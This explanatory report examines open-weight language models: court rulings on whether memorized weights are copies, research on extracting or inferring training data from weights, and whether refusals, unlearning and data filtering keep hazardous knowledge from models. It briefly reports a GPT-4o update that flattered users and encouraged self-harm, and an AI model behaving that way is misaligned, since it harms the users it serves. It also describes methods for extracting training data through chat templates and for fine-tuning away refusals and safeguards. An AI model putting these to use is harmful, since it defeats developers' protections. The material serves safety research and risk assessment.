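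On November 11, 2025, the Regional Court of Munich I ruled largely in favor of GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for composers, lyricists and music publishers, in its case against OpenAI. The case concerned lyrics by nine German authors, large parts of which ChatGPT reproduced word for word in response to simple requests, according to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025). GEMA won an injunction, damages and a right to information. According to CMS's *GEMA vs. OpenAI*, the court held that both storing the lyrics in the model's parameters and reproducing them in answers were unlawful.

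OpenAI had relied on an EU exception that allows people to copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining, which is automated analysis to find patterns. De Bandt's *GEMA vs. OpenAI* explains that, in the court's view, the exception can cover training, but only if the training doesn't result in memorization. A developer who relies on the exception would therefore need to know what the finished model has memorized before deciding whether the training was lawful.

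The same court went further in a case against Suno, an American company whose service generates songs from short descriptions. *KI-Urteil* (2026), a report on the German music site laut.de, lists the six songs in the case, including "Daddy Cool", "Forever Young" and "Mambo No. 5". The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the court compared the model to JPEG and MP3 files, which discard some detail but still hold a copy. The court found that the model's memorization of the songs infringed copyright, and that offering the model to the public was a separate infringement.

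The court treated Suno's offer of its model as communication to the public, even though Suno provides the model as a service. If higher courts agree, keeping the weights private wouldn't protect a company in Germany from this kind of claim. Publishing them would presumably be no safer, since the public would receive the model itself.

Neither judgment is final. MME (2026) reports that OpenAI appealed in early December 2025, and HLC's *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists the case as pending at the Munich Higher Regional Court. The OpenAI decision covers only the nine lyrics in dispute, as the European Audiovisual Observatory notes, and does not declare every language model a copy of its training data.

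The EU Court of Justice could eventually settle the question for all member states, but its first generative AI case may not do so. In *Like Company v Google*, a Hungarian publisher complains about the Gemini chatbot's use of its news articles. Advocate General Szpunar advised the Court on November 3 to treat the questions about training as hypothetical, because nothing supported the assumption that Google had trained Gemini on those articles (*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, 2026). He discussed the questions anyway, but he reserved the right to change his views, and his opinion doesn't bind the Court.

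### Getty's case in London

One week before the OpenAI judgment, the High Court in London ruled for Stability AI against the picture agency Getty Images. This case did involve downloadable weights. Getty had dropped its claim about training after accepting that there was no evidence the training took place in the UK. It still argued that the image generator Stable Diffusion was an infringing copy, which Stability AI had imported into the UK and distributed there.

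Adde's *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2026) reports that, on the evidence, the weights never contained or stored copies of Getty's photographs. But Getty hadn't tried to prove that they did. Barry Sookman's *Copyright infringement and AI insights from Stability AI v Getty* (2025) explains that Getty thought it only had to show that making the weights would have infringed its copyright if Stability AI had made them in the UK. Judge Joanna Smith disagreed and held that an infringing copy must itself be a copy.

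The courts in the Suno case and *Getty* reached opposite conclusions about the models, but the rulings conflict less than The Freelance suggests in calling them directly contradictory. GEMA brought evidence that Suno's model reproduced the works, while Getty argued that it didn't need such evidence. *Getty* therefore gives little indication of how a British judge would rule if a publisher could generate all of *Harry Potter* from a model like Llama 3.1 70B.

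Part of the judgment would even help that publisher. Mondaq's *Getty fails in the UK courts in its secondary copyright infringement claims* notes that the judge accepted that an "article" in the statute can be intangible, such as an electronic file. Stability AI therefore didn't win on the ground that weights are intangible, and under this reasoning that defense won't be available if a claimant proves that published weights contain a copy.

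Getty received permission to appeal in December 2025. The judge said the question has "potentially far-reaching ramifications for AI models" (Tobitt, 2025). The appeal reached the Court of Appeal in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* (2026).

If Getty wins, the ruling could affect almost only published weights. Taylor Wessing (2026) points out that only the downloadable version of Stable Diffusion brought the weights into the UK. The web version ran on servers abroad, so it would presumably not infringe, and Stability AI could keep serving British users through it. Developers would then have a strong legal reason to offer a query service from another country instead of publishing the weights, even if both gave users the same model.

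### What Kadrey v. Meta established about Llama

In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Richard Kadrey and other authors sued Meta for training Llama on their books. In June 2025, Judge Vince Chhabria in California ruled that the training was fair use, but stressed that the authors had presented too little evidence of harm to the market for their books. He also rejected their claim that Llama itself was an infringing adaptation, or "derivative work", of their books.

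The judge also ruled against the authors on outputs, finding that Llama wouldn't produce more than about 50 words from any of their books, even in response to prompts designed to extract the text. For *Sandman Slim*, this agrees with Cooper and colleagues, who found coverage below 0.4 percent for every model and threshold they reported.

The judge's finding is harder to reconcile with the results for *We Were Eight Years in Power*, since Coates was also among the authors suing Meta. Cooper and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized most of that book, although they could not extract some long sections however much of the preceding text they supplied. The two findings can both be right, because the researchers extracted the book in separate pieces of 50 tokens, or about 38 words, which is shorter than the judge's limit. Together, those pieces could still make up most of a book.

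*Kadrey* is therefore weak authority for the claim that Llama models don't contain copies of books. The ruling concerned particular books and the evidence the plaintiffs brought. Lemley and Cooper say that US courts have rejected the theory that a model is automatically a derivative work of everything in its training data, but haven't yet decided whether a model is a copy of the works it has memorized. With more than 100 generative AI copyright cases pending, an author whose book a model has heavily memorized may well ask a court to decide this.

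### What a destruction order could achieve

American copyright law allows courts to order the destruction of infringing copies. Courts have done this with bootleg DVDs, and Cooper and colleagues argue that they could do it with models. If a model exists only on its developer's servers, such an order would be completely effective but very harsh, because it would also destroy everything else the model can do. A judge might prefer damages or a less drastic fix. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* suggested output filters, licences and retraining future versions as ways to comply with the ruling, since developers can't easily remove training data from a finished model.

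Developers can't rely on filters once other people have the weights. A court could order the developer to delete its own copies and stop distributing the model. The copyright owner could ask hosting sites to remove other uploads and could sue companies that run the model, because downloading the weights would have made another copy. Copyright owners can therefore pursue more parties than the Federal Trade Commission has reached with its deletion orders, which bind the company that accepted them. But, as with erasure requests, they have to find each copy first.

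Damages could matter more than the destruction of infringing copies. Cooper and colleagues imagine a court finding that Llama 3.1 70B contains infringing copies of 3 percent of Books3, a figure they stress they haven't measured. That would be about 6,000 books, and at the US maximum of $150,000 per work, the damages could reach $900 million. The model had 105,029 downloads from Hugging Face in May 2025 alone, but because the maximum applies to each work, more downloads wouldn't automatically increase the damages.

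For *Harry Potter*, copies of the weights that survive a destruction order would probably do little further damage, since anyone determined not to pay can find a pirated ebook. The owner of an unpublished manuscript or a subscription archive could lose much more. To stop the release, that owner would need to prove memorization before the developer published the weights, but outsiders can usually run a test like Cooper and colleagues' only after publication.

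## What weights reveal about a developer's own training data

Unlike outside authors, a developer has both the weights and the complete training set, so it can test before release whether its data can be extracted from the model. Developers usually most want to protect their post-training data, such as questions with worked answers, sample conversations and mathematics problems with checkable solutions. A developer may write this material itself, pay specialists for it, or license it from a publisher or data vendor on terms that forbid passing it on. Many developers publish weights to attract users but keep this data secret, along with how much of each kind of training data they used and in what order.

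### Sampling post-training examples from a model

One simple attack uses the chat template, the tokens that mark where the user's message begins and where the model's reply should start. Developers typically introduce these tokens only in post-training, so a model associates them with post-training data. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) gave models only the part of the template that comes before a user's message. The models then generated a user's question and an answer to it. Users of a query service can't normally do this because the provider's software fills in the template. The researchers think someone might find a way around that, but they tested only open models.

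The outputs could have been training examples or just plausible new ones. To find out, the researchers searched the 939,000 examples from the first stage of OLMo 2's post-training for the closest match to each output. They compared texts in two ways:

$$\text{string}(a,b)=1-\frac{\text{Lev}(a,b)}{\max(|a|,|b|)}\qquad\qquad \text{meaning}(a,b)=e(a)\cdot e(b)$$

Lev(a, b) is the smallest number of single-character changes needed to turn text a into text b, and |a| and |b| are the lengths of the texts. e(a) is the embedding of a, a list of numbers that a separate model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Both scores are 1 for identical texts.

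One output was a multiple-choice question about the value of 12³ × 6⁴ ÷ 432. A training example had the same question and correct answer, 5184, but four different wrong answers. String matching missed the pair because its string score was 0.699, well below the usual cutoff of 0.9. The meaning score was 0.986, above the researchers' cutoff of 0.95. In 100,000 outputs from the 13-billion-weight OLMo 2, string matching found almost no memorization. Matching by meaning found at least ten times as much, which the researchers call a conservative estimate.

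The higher count is the right one for a competitor, who can train on the question regardless of the wrong answers. It is weaker evidence for a publisher that licensed exam questions to the developer and is trying to prove copying, because two teachers can independently write nearly the same exercise. Barbero and colleagues chose the 0.95 cutoff by hand, and fairly high scores are normal on this scale. Even when they gave the model only an end-of-text marker, the closest match averaged 0.857, compared with 0.892 for the chat markers.

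Some examples leaked much more than others. The model was more likely to reproduce an example if its earlier training data contained similar ones, or if the post-training set contained several versions of the same problem. An expensive problem that resembles nothing on the web may therefore be less likely to leak than a routine one.

Sampling without a real prefix can also recover exact text. In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026), the longest stretch of copied training text averaged 53 tokens in unprompted outputs from OLMo 3 and 27 tokens in outputs prompted with a real prefix. The experiment measured copied training text in general, not just post-training examples.

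Barbero and colleagues also tested Open-Reasoner-Zero, whose developers used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for solving problems correctly. This training doesn't directly teach a model to write the problems, yet the model reproduced some of them word for word. The probability of generating some problems rose from 10⁻¹¹ in the base model to 10⁻⁵ after training, and the researchers couldn't explain why. At 10⁻⁵, a problem should appear about once in 100,000 samples, and someone with the weights can easily generate that many.

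### Training a new model on the recovered data

The researchers then checked whether the recovered data was useful. They collected about 930,000 generated examples, cleaned them with Google's Gemini 2.5, and used them to fine-tune the seven-billion-weight OLMo 2 base model. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same base model on the original dataset.

| Test | Original data | Recovered data |
|---|---|---|
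| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 73.8% | 78.5% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 61.2% | 60.5% |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 20.8% | 17.1% |
| Following instructions (IFE) | 66.2% | 50.3% |

On four other tests, the model trained on recovered data did better than the one trained on the original data or came within one point of it. Barbero and colleagues call the performance comparable except on following instructions. That is a little generous, because the competition mathematics score was also nearly a fifth lower. They repeated the experiment with reinforcement learning, and training on 57,000 recovered mathematics problems again gave results comparable to training on the original data.

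So the recovered data is a workable substitute, but the scores don't show that memorized examples made it work. A model can also learn a lot from a stronger model's answers to new questions.

The researchers could check for copying only in models whose post-training data was already public, so extracting it exposed nothing secret. They sampled Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B Instruct in the same way and got plausible Python questions and mathematics problems, but outsiders can't confirm that Alibaba trained on them. OLMo 2 went through standard post-training, so the result probably carries over to many other models, though nobody outside the companies that developed them can say how much of their data would be extracted.

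### Inferring the data from changes in the weights

Weights can also reveal something about training data that the model never quotes. Developers often publish both a base model and a fine-tuned version, and the difference between the two sets of weights comes from the fine-tuning data. Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, used that difference to search for public documents that would change the base model in the same way. Their method, SELECT, looks for the set of documents B that makes this sum as large as possible:

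$$\sum_{x\in B} u(x)\cdot(\theta_f-\theta_0)$$

θ₀ and θ_f are the weights of the base and fine-tuned models, and u(x) is the change that a training step on document x would make to the base model. The sum is large if the documents together push the weights in the direction that fine-tuning moved them. An exact search would take far too long, so the program adds one document at a time. It also checks points between the two models, since the best direction changes during training.

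In the main test, the researchers fine-tuned a version of GPT-2 to sort news stories from the AG News dataset into four categories. They then used SELECT to choose 1,000 of 10,000 Wikipedia passages, with the fine-tuned model supplying the category labels. A new model trained on those passages sorted news stories with 80 percent accuracy, compared with about 65 percent for training on randomly chosen passages and 88 percent for training on the real data. The method did less well on other tasks. For film reviews, accuracy rose from 55 to 64 percent, while the real data gave 81 percent and guessing would give 50 percent.

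SELECT doesn't recover the original news stories. The passages it chose were hardly closer to the real data than random ones, by the researchers' measure of distance between datasets. But the results improved as the researchers mixed more of the real training data into the pool, which suggests that SELECT can pick out the true examples if they are already public. This poses little risk to a company that licensed a private archive, but it could expose which public web pages a company quietly used to build its dataset.

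A competitor might also want to know how much of each kind of data went into fine-tuning. *WARP* (Huang, Goyal et al., 2026) estimates this by blending the base and fine-tuned weights in 15 different proportions to imitate the missing stages of training. At each stage, it measures how strongly sample texts of each kind would push the model toward its final weights. A small neural network then turns these measurements into estimated shares.

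On BERT, WARP's estimate of each category's share of the data was off by an average of 0.046, or about 5 percentage points. On a small GPT-2 model, the average error was 0.104, compared with 0.154 for guessing that all the shares were equal. The method needs a list of possible categories and sample texts from each, and these tests used simple categories such as news topics and review ratings. WARP hasn't been tested on large models, which go through several kinds of post-training on dozens of kinds of data, so for now it poses little threat to the secrecy of a company's training recipe.

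Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) examined small released chat models in *Watch the Weights*. They extracted the main directions in which fine-tuning had changed each model's weights, found the texts that matched each direction most strongly, and had another model describe them. The descriptions pointed to mathematics in Llama, emojis in Qwen, and prompts for the image generator Midjourney in all three models tested, including OLMo. OLMo's public data contained Midjourney prompts in about one example in a thousand. But the method found no sign of political content, which made up roughly 2 to 4 percent of that data. The method can therefore reveal topics in the training data, but failing to find a topic does not show that it was absent.

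A developer can hide some of the traces that fine-tuning leaves in a model. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compares the internal values that base and fine-tuned models compute while processing unrelated text. Each fine-tuned model was trained on one narrow subject, such as false facts about baking cakes. Given this comparison, an AI agent identified specific details of the fine-tuning over 30 times better than agents that could only chat with the models. Mixing ordinary pre-training data into the fine-tuning data removed most of the trace, though in some cases the model then learned the intended subject less well.

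### What people inferred from gpt-oss

OpenAI has said little about the training data for gpt-oss, except that it was trillions of tokens of text with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge. In September 2025, an outside researcher looked for more information about the data in the model's weights. A language model stores a list of numbers for each token in its vocabulary, and the researcher measured how large those numbers were for each of the roughly 200,000 tokens in gpt-oss.

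About 936 tokens had very small numbers. The researcher concluded that these tokens had probably never appeared in training, because many developers shrink all weights slightly at every step and nothing would have pushed these tokens' numbers back up. The English tokens with the largest numbers included "code", "logic" and "accordingly". This might mean that training ended with reinforcement learning on programming, or only that words used in reasoning get larger updates. Some of the other tokens with large numbers were phrases from Chinese gambling and adult websites.

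GPT-5, which OpenAI offers only as a service, uses the same vocabulary as gpt-oss, so the researcher could use the open model's weights to choose what to ask GPT-5. The researcher asked both models to translate 50 of the Chinese tokens, four times each. A model could not know the meaning of a token that never appeared in its training data. The models translated some tokens reliably and failed on many others, and the researcher concluded that OpenAI had trained both on phrases from adult websites.

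Commenters objected that the size of a token's numbers has many causes, so a proper test would vary them one at a time. They also objected that the argument about unused tokens assumes details of OpenAI's training method that the company may not have published. Another commenter asked whether there was any reason to care about the finding. Someone replied that AI companies do scrape the whole internet but usually filter out unwanted content, so the finding suggests that the filtering could be better.

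The technical objections seriously weaken the guess about how training ended. They weaken the translation test less, because it used the sizes only to choose tokens. But that test can't show where a phrase came from. The models tended to recognize phrases that appear more often on the code-sharing site GitHub, where some projects contain spam and others contain lists of terms for moderators to block. OpenAI may therefore have trained on a blocklist without ever training on an adult website.

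Sampling gives a similarly rough picture of the training data. In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, Kwon and Zou (2026) gave 16 open models short, neutral openings such as "Actually," and recorded what they wrote about. The gpt-oss models wrote about programming 27.1 percent of the time and mathematics 24.6 percent, which adds little to what OpenAI had already disclosed. They wrote about law less than 0.2 percent of the time, but Kwon and Zou note that they aren't necessarily worse than other models on legal tests, so the topics a model favors are poor evidence of what its developer trained it on.

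### What a competitor gains

A competitor can benefit from a developer's post-training data without having the model's weights. It can query the model through an API and train its own model on the answers, which is called distillation. Developers routinely do this with their own models. Barbero and colleagues point out that if a model repeats some of its training data, distillation also passes on part of the original dataset.

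Companies have reportedly done this to one another on a large scale. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In a joint advisory from September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accuse six Chinese companies of similar campaigns. The agencies list 18 models that Moonshot used, all of them closed except the smaller gpt-oss model.

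That list suggests that competitors mainly want the outputs of the strongest models, which are mostly closed. They gain less from extracting data from a weaker open model, especially since they can already run and fine-tune the model itself. The recovered data is most useful for training a different model, perhaps a larger one.

A provider can defend against distillation that happens through its own service. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that new methods reduced the amount of data distillers collected by about 90 to 99 percent. A developer has no similar defense for published weights. The companies with the most to lose are probably those that publish a small model and sell access to a large one trained on the same curated examples, because sampling the small model could expose data that gives the large one its advantage.

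### Why developers guard this data better

A company that publishes its weights bears the loss itself if a competitor extracts its post-training data. It also gets the benefits of publishing, so it has good reason to compare the two carefully. Before release, it can run Barbero and colleagues' test on its own dataset and cancel if too much of the data can be extracted. The company could still measure the leak badly, and string matching could underestimate it by a factor of ten, but regulators have little reason to protect a company from its own mistake.

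Licensed data is a harder case because a leak also harms the vendor. A vendor can negotiate for tests before release or for compensation afterwards, which gives the developer a financial reason to be careful. Someone whose phone number was on a scraped web page has no contract with the developer and probably doesn't know the model exists. The same is true of someone whose friend typed their medical history into a chatbot, if the developer later used that conversation for post-training.

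A company's decision to publish weights therefore suggests that it is comfortable with the risk to its own data, but is very weak evidence about the risk to other people. Withholding the dataset to protect the company's investment can leave those people worse off because, unlike with OLMo, outsiders cannot check most of what the model has memorized about them.

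## Hazardous knowledge and what extraction means for it

Extraction tests detect text copied from the training data, so they miss most of what makes a model's hazardous knowledge dangerous. Someone planning a biological attack can use working instructions in any wording, unlike a competitor who wants a developer's exact training examples.

### Reciting, answering and relearning

A model trained on documents about weapons may be able to recite passages from them. It may also be able to explain how to make a weapon in words that appear in none of the documents. If the developer then trains the model to refuse questions about weapons, someone with the weights may be able to restore its ability to answer with further training. Testers need a different method for each of these three cases.

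| | What the model does | How testers measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Recitation | Reproduces a particular document almost word for word | Extraction tests |
| Learned knowledge | Answers in new words, drawing on many documents | Questions and practical tasks, with experts' scores for comparison |
| Restored ability | Does something after further training that the released version refused to do or did badly | The same questions and tasks, after testers have fine-tuned the model as an attacker might |

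The standard extraction test requires an exact match, so a model that correctly explained a dangerous procedure in its own words would score zero, while one that recited the contents page of a biology textbook would score well. Looser matching helps only a little. Comparing texts by meaning, as Barbero and colleagues did, can catch a paraphrase of one training example, but an answer that draws on a hundred papers may not closely resemble any of them. Testers also usually run extraction tests on the model as released, so the results don't measure what it could do after fine-tuning.

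### Why refusals and unlearning protect less

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that users can leave out any filters a developer publishes alongside a model. Refusals are harder to avoid because they are part of the model's trained behavior, but refusal training changes how the model responds to a request and leaves most of the underlying knowledge in place. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* reports that when OpenAI trained gpt-oss to stop refusing, refusals fell to nearly zero and the model kept its general abilities. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open text models that people have fine-tuned to disable safeguards.

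Unlearning is more ambitious because it tries to remove the knowledge itself. Doing this exactly means retraining the model without the unwanted data, which is very expensive for a large model. Developers therefore use approximate methods, which adjust the finished model until it performs as if it had never learned the material. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that fine-tuning could consistently undo the existing methods within several hundred steps, each a small update to the weights. The paper quotes an earlier study's explanation that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" around a model's abilities, creating the illusion that the abilities themselves have changed. Liu and colleagues' results with novels fit this explanation.

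O'Brien and colleagues also tested circuit breaking, one of the strongest approximate methods, which trains a model to scramble its internal processing of hazardous text. It worked well against hostile prompts but quickly lost its effect when the researchers fine-tuned the model on ordinary text unrelated to biology. A company that adapts a downloaded model to its own documents could remove the protection without meaning to.

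When safeguards fail on a model that users can only query through a provider's service, the provider can replace the model. OpenAI did this in April 2025, after outside testers found that an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI couldn't have replaced downloaded copies of its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which according to Casper and colleagues had over 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face.

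### Models that never saw the material

If developers can't reliably remove hazardous knowledge from a finished model, they can try to keep the model from learning it by filtering the training data. They also filter out personal details, but a filter for hazardous knowledge has to find whole topics, and no single phrase identifies a topic.

O'Brien and colleagues built such a filter for biology related to weapons. A program flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a specialist vocabulary. A small language model could then read the flagged documents and clear the harmless ones. The vocabulary list alone flagged about 8 percent of documents, many of them ordinary science. Filtering used less than 1 percent as much computing power as training.

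The researchers then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens. They trained one on the unfiltered data, another on data without the documents that the vocabulary list had flagged, and a third on filtered data with some of the harmless flagged documents restored for the last part of training. All the models had the same design and amount of training, so the researchers could attribute differences in the models' knowledge to the filter.

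To measure that knowledge, the researchers used a public set of multiple-choice questions about topics that are relevant to biological weapons but fairly harmless in themselves. Always choosing the longest of the four answers gave a score of 46 percent, when random guessing would give 25, so the researchers discarded questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model rated each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and their scores on unrelated subjects didn't noticeably fall.

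The filtered models also showed substantial resistance to fine-tuning through 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, more than ten times what the best earlier safeguards had withstood. Fine-tuning on unrelated text didn't restore the missing knowledge at all, presumably because the weights had no suppressed version of it to uncover.

Three hundred million tokens is not much data. It is less than 0.1 percent of what the models saw in training, and Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that the computing would cost less than $100. O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone able to fine-tune a model for a hundred steps could probably continue for thousands, but argue that the main obstacle would be getting suitable data. The dataset they used, along with other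 questions and texts from the same project, cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble. They leave open how closely the difficulty of collecting such data is related to the danger of training on it.

Filtering also protects less when the user can supply the missing information. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert could answer only with a particular scientific abstract at hand. With the abstract in the prompt, the filtered models did about as well as one would expect of an unfiltered model. Circuit breaking reduced this ability, so the two methods complement each other, but no combination of defenses withstood every attack in the study. The provider of a query service could use this limit to its advantage by training a model without the hazardous material and connecting it to a restricted library only for researchers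 it trusts.

Filtering works better for some kinds of harm than others. Removing toxic text from training data hasn't reliably made models resistant to producing it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this is because insulting someone requires no precise facts, whereas scientific knowledge comes from a small share of documents that a filter can find. Casper and colleagues add that the effects of filtering seem to last longer when it removes a whole scientific field than when it removes a narrow topic within it. The main evidence for durable filtering comes from small models that had no chat training and knew only a moderate amount of biology even without a filter. A larger model might infer more from the documents that remain.

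### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

OpenAI faced this problem in practice with gpt-oss, because anyone could fine-tune the model after its release in August 2025. The company reused filters it had built for GPT-4o to do the biosecurity filtering before pre-training. According to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, OpenAI also roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets.

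Halving the datasets seems to have achieved little. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose training data hadn't been reduced in the same way, and found them about equally good at biology. Casper and colleagues cite this as a case of ineffective filtering. But it is weaker evidence than they suggest about whether removing hazardous documents works, because the comparison mainly tested the effect of halving datasets. A model trained on half the papers about a subject can still learn the subject from them, whereas the filter in Deep Ignorance left very little to learn from.

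For the worst-case test, OpenAI assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training software, relevant data and a budget of millions of dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. Acting as that attacker, its staff trained the larger gpt-oss model to comply with harmful requests, and made one version as capable as they could in biology and another in cybersecurity.

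The threshold was "High" in OpenAI's framework. A model reaches it in biology if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, in creating known biological threats. The biology version did well on written questions but worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. It scored below OpenAI's closed model o3 on all but one of the company's biology tests, and OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High. The cybersecurity version also fell short of o3. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that neither version reached High.

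OpenAI had three outside parties review the method: the testing organization METR, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI adopted 11, including 9 of the 12 marked most urgent. The result is fairly strong evidence of what a well-funded attacker could have done with gpt-oss at the time, but it isn't an upper limit. OpenAI acknowledges that its training sets were small and that more extensive retraining might have added knowledge that its method didn't.

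OpenAI also asked whether the release would give the public a more dangerous model than those already available. It first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, the strongest open model when testing began. SecureBio found that the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally did better. Two more Chinese models, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, came out during testing, and OpenAI found them competitive with the fine-tuned gpt-oss. It concluded that the release might add a little biological capability but wouldn't significantly advance what open models could do. If anything, the comparison overstated gpt-oss's lead, since OpenAI hadn't fine-tuned the rival models.

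### Leaving viruses out of biological models

Some models learn from genetic sequences instead of text. The Arc Institute trained Evo 2 on DNA from all domains of life, about 9 trillion base pairs according to *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026). The institute published the weights, code and training data, but the data excluded viruses that infect humans, other animals, plants and fungi. *The time window before biological AI spreads* notes that this exclusion made the model worse at modelling human virus sequences and at making predictions about them.

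*Training-Data Extraction from Genomic Language Models* (2026) tests whether Evo 2 recites its training data. In 304 runs, it prompts the model with a short stretch of DNA from a virus that infects bacteria, or from a plasmid (a small loop of DNA, usually from a bacterium), and compares the model's continuation with the training set. The paper separates this from research on whether data exclusion survives fine-tuning. Evo 2 has no copy of the excluded viruses to recite because they were never in its training set, and an extraction test can't show how easily someone could teach the model about them later.

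Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) examined Evo 2 in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* and concluded that excluding viruses from the training data may not be very effective by itself. In some cases fine-tuning quickly recovered the missing knowledge, and the model may already have contained some information useful for misuse despite the exclusion. But nobody had a version of Evo 2 trained with the viruses, so it was hard to say how much ability the exclusion had removed.

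In October 2026, Maiwald and colleagues filled that gap for proteins. They trained models with 8 million to 3 billion weights, in pairs that differed only in whether the training data included viral proteins. Leaving those proteins out made the models worse at predictions about viruses and hardly affected predictions about other proteins. The difference grew with model size. But fine-tuning on the missing data restored nearly all of the lost performance, and even the largest model needed less than $80 of computing.

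The cost rose with model size, so it might become a real obstacle for much larger models. The researchers trained each model only once and measured how well it predicted properties of proteins, which is very different from measuring whether it could help someone cause harm. They conclude that excluding data isn't a robust safeguard without control over access to the model or to the missing data. Controlling the data looks promising, because to model a family of viruses well, the models mostly needed sequences from that family.

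Excluding hazardous data from training seems to protect a model only as long as that data is hard to get. Attackers could afford the computing in both the text and the protein experiments, but most of the relevant protein sequences are in public databases, while assembling a good collection of texts about weapons takes experts and money.

Excluding hazardous data from training is also voluntary. *Extending protein language models to a viral genomic scale* describes models whose training data includes viruses that cause human disease. It argues that the risk is low because the models analyse sequences and don't write new ones. The distinction is reasonable, but Maiwald and colleagues studied models that were also built to analyse proteins, and they consider the misuse of such models a serious concern.

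### Whether public information makes the added risk small

A common argument for publishing weights is that a model trained on public documents can reveal only what is already public. This is mostly right for recitation, because a search engine will usually find the same document more reliably. O'Brien and colleagues similarly argue that a model that needs a search tool to find hazardous information probably adds little, because a person could use the tool directly. But recitation could reveal something new if the developer trained the model on documents that the public can't read, such as a laboratory's internal manual or a paper that its publisher has withdrawn.

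The argument that a model poses little risk because its training data was public is weaker for learned knowledge. The papers behind the $200,000 dataset were available to scientists, but experts still had to choose the relevant ones and turn them into usable material. A model trained on unfiltered data has learned from such papers and can answer follow-up questions from someone who wouldn't understand them. Some of OpenAI's tests used laboratory procedures that scientists had written down from their own experience and that weren't online, because much practical skill never appears in papers. If a model falls short of experts on such tests, as gpt-oss did, that is better evidence of low risk than the fact that its training data was public.

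Another version of the argument is that other open models are already just as capable. It helped justify the release of gpt-oss, but it depends heavily on timing. The two Chinese models that came out during OpenAI's tests made gpt-oss look less risky without changing it. If every developer reasons this way, each release also helps justify the next. If ten successive models are each 5 percent more useful to an attacker than the best one before, the tenth is 63 percent more useful than the original, even though no single release adds much. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* warns of this and recommends considering absolute risk as well as marginal risk. It also says that even small open models may eventually reach the High threshold if progress continues, and by then a comparison with other open models would offer little reassurance.

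### Illegal images

Possessing images of child sexual abuse is a crime in most countries, even when the images are publicly available, and every further copy harms the child again. Casper and colleagues describe filtering such images out of training data as a widely accepted part of building safer models. Developers can't assume that a dataset is free of them, because researchers have found abusive material in large public collections.

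An image model that has memorized one of these pictures could reproduce a record of a real crime. It could also generate a new picture that matches nothing in its training data, and the evidence suggests this is the more common problem. According to Casper and colleagues, modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic abuse material. An extraction test that finds no copied pictures therefore isn't evidence that a model can't be used to generate new ones.

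Filtering out known illegal images reduces the risk that a model will reproduce them, but may not prevent it from generating new ones, because it can combine things it learned from lawful pictures. According to Casper and colleagues, it is an open question how often harmful abilities emerge from filtered data. Many developers also block websites with a lot of adult content, though they follow no common standard.

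Outsiders can't check a model for memorized abuse images the way they check for memorized novels. Cooper and colleagues could compare Llama's output with the text of *Harry Potter*, but a researcher can't lawfully collect abuse images for comparison or generate thousands of outputs to see what appears. It is safer to compare the training data with digital fingerprints of known illegal images, which specialist organizations maintain so that others don't have to handle the images. This works best before training, and it misses images that nobody has yet reported.

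The dispute over whether weights contain copies could also have more serious consequences here than in copyright. If a criminal court treated a memorized abuse image the way the Munich court treated memorized lyrics, distributing the weights or keeping a downloaded copy could be an offense. The copyright rulings don't settle that question. But a developer that finds such images in its training data after training has a strong reason to retrain the model without them before publishing it, since approximate unlearning might leave the images recoverable.

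## Reducing extractable content before release

Output filters and query limits don't apply to published weights, so any protection for people in the training data has to come from the data itself or from how the developer trains the model. *Apertus* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models from the Swiss AI Initiative, gives a similar reason for cleaning the data before training.

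### Removing duplicates

Models memorize repeated text more readily, so removing duplicates is an obvious first step. A program compares documents, or shorter passages, and keeps one copy of each. *Unmasking the Secret Code*, a 2026 OpenAI study by Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues, cites earlier research that found this reduces memorization. Removing duplicates also costs little compared with training.

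No particular number of copies of a record is safe. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) reports that extraction rises sharply once a record appears often enough in the fine-tuning data, but that the threshold varies a lot between models and even between training runs.

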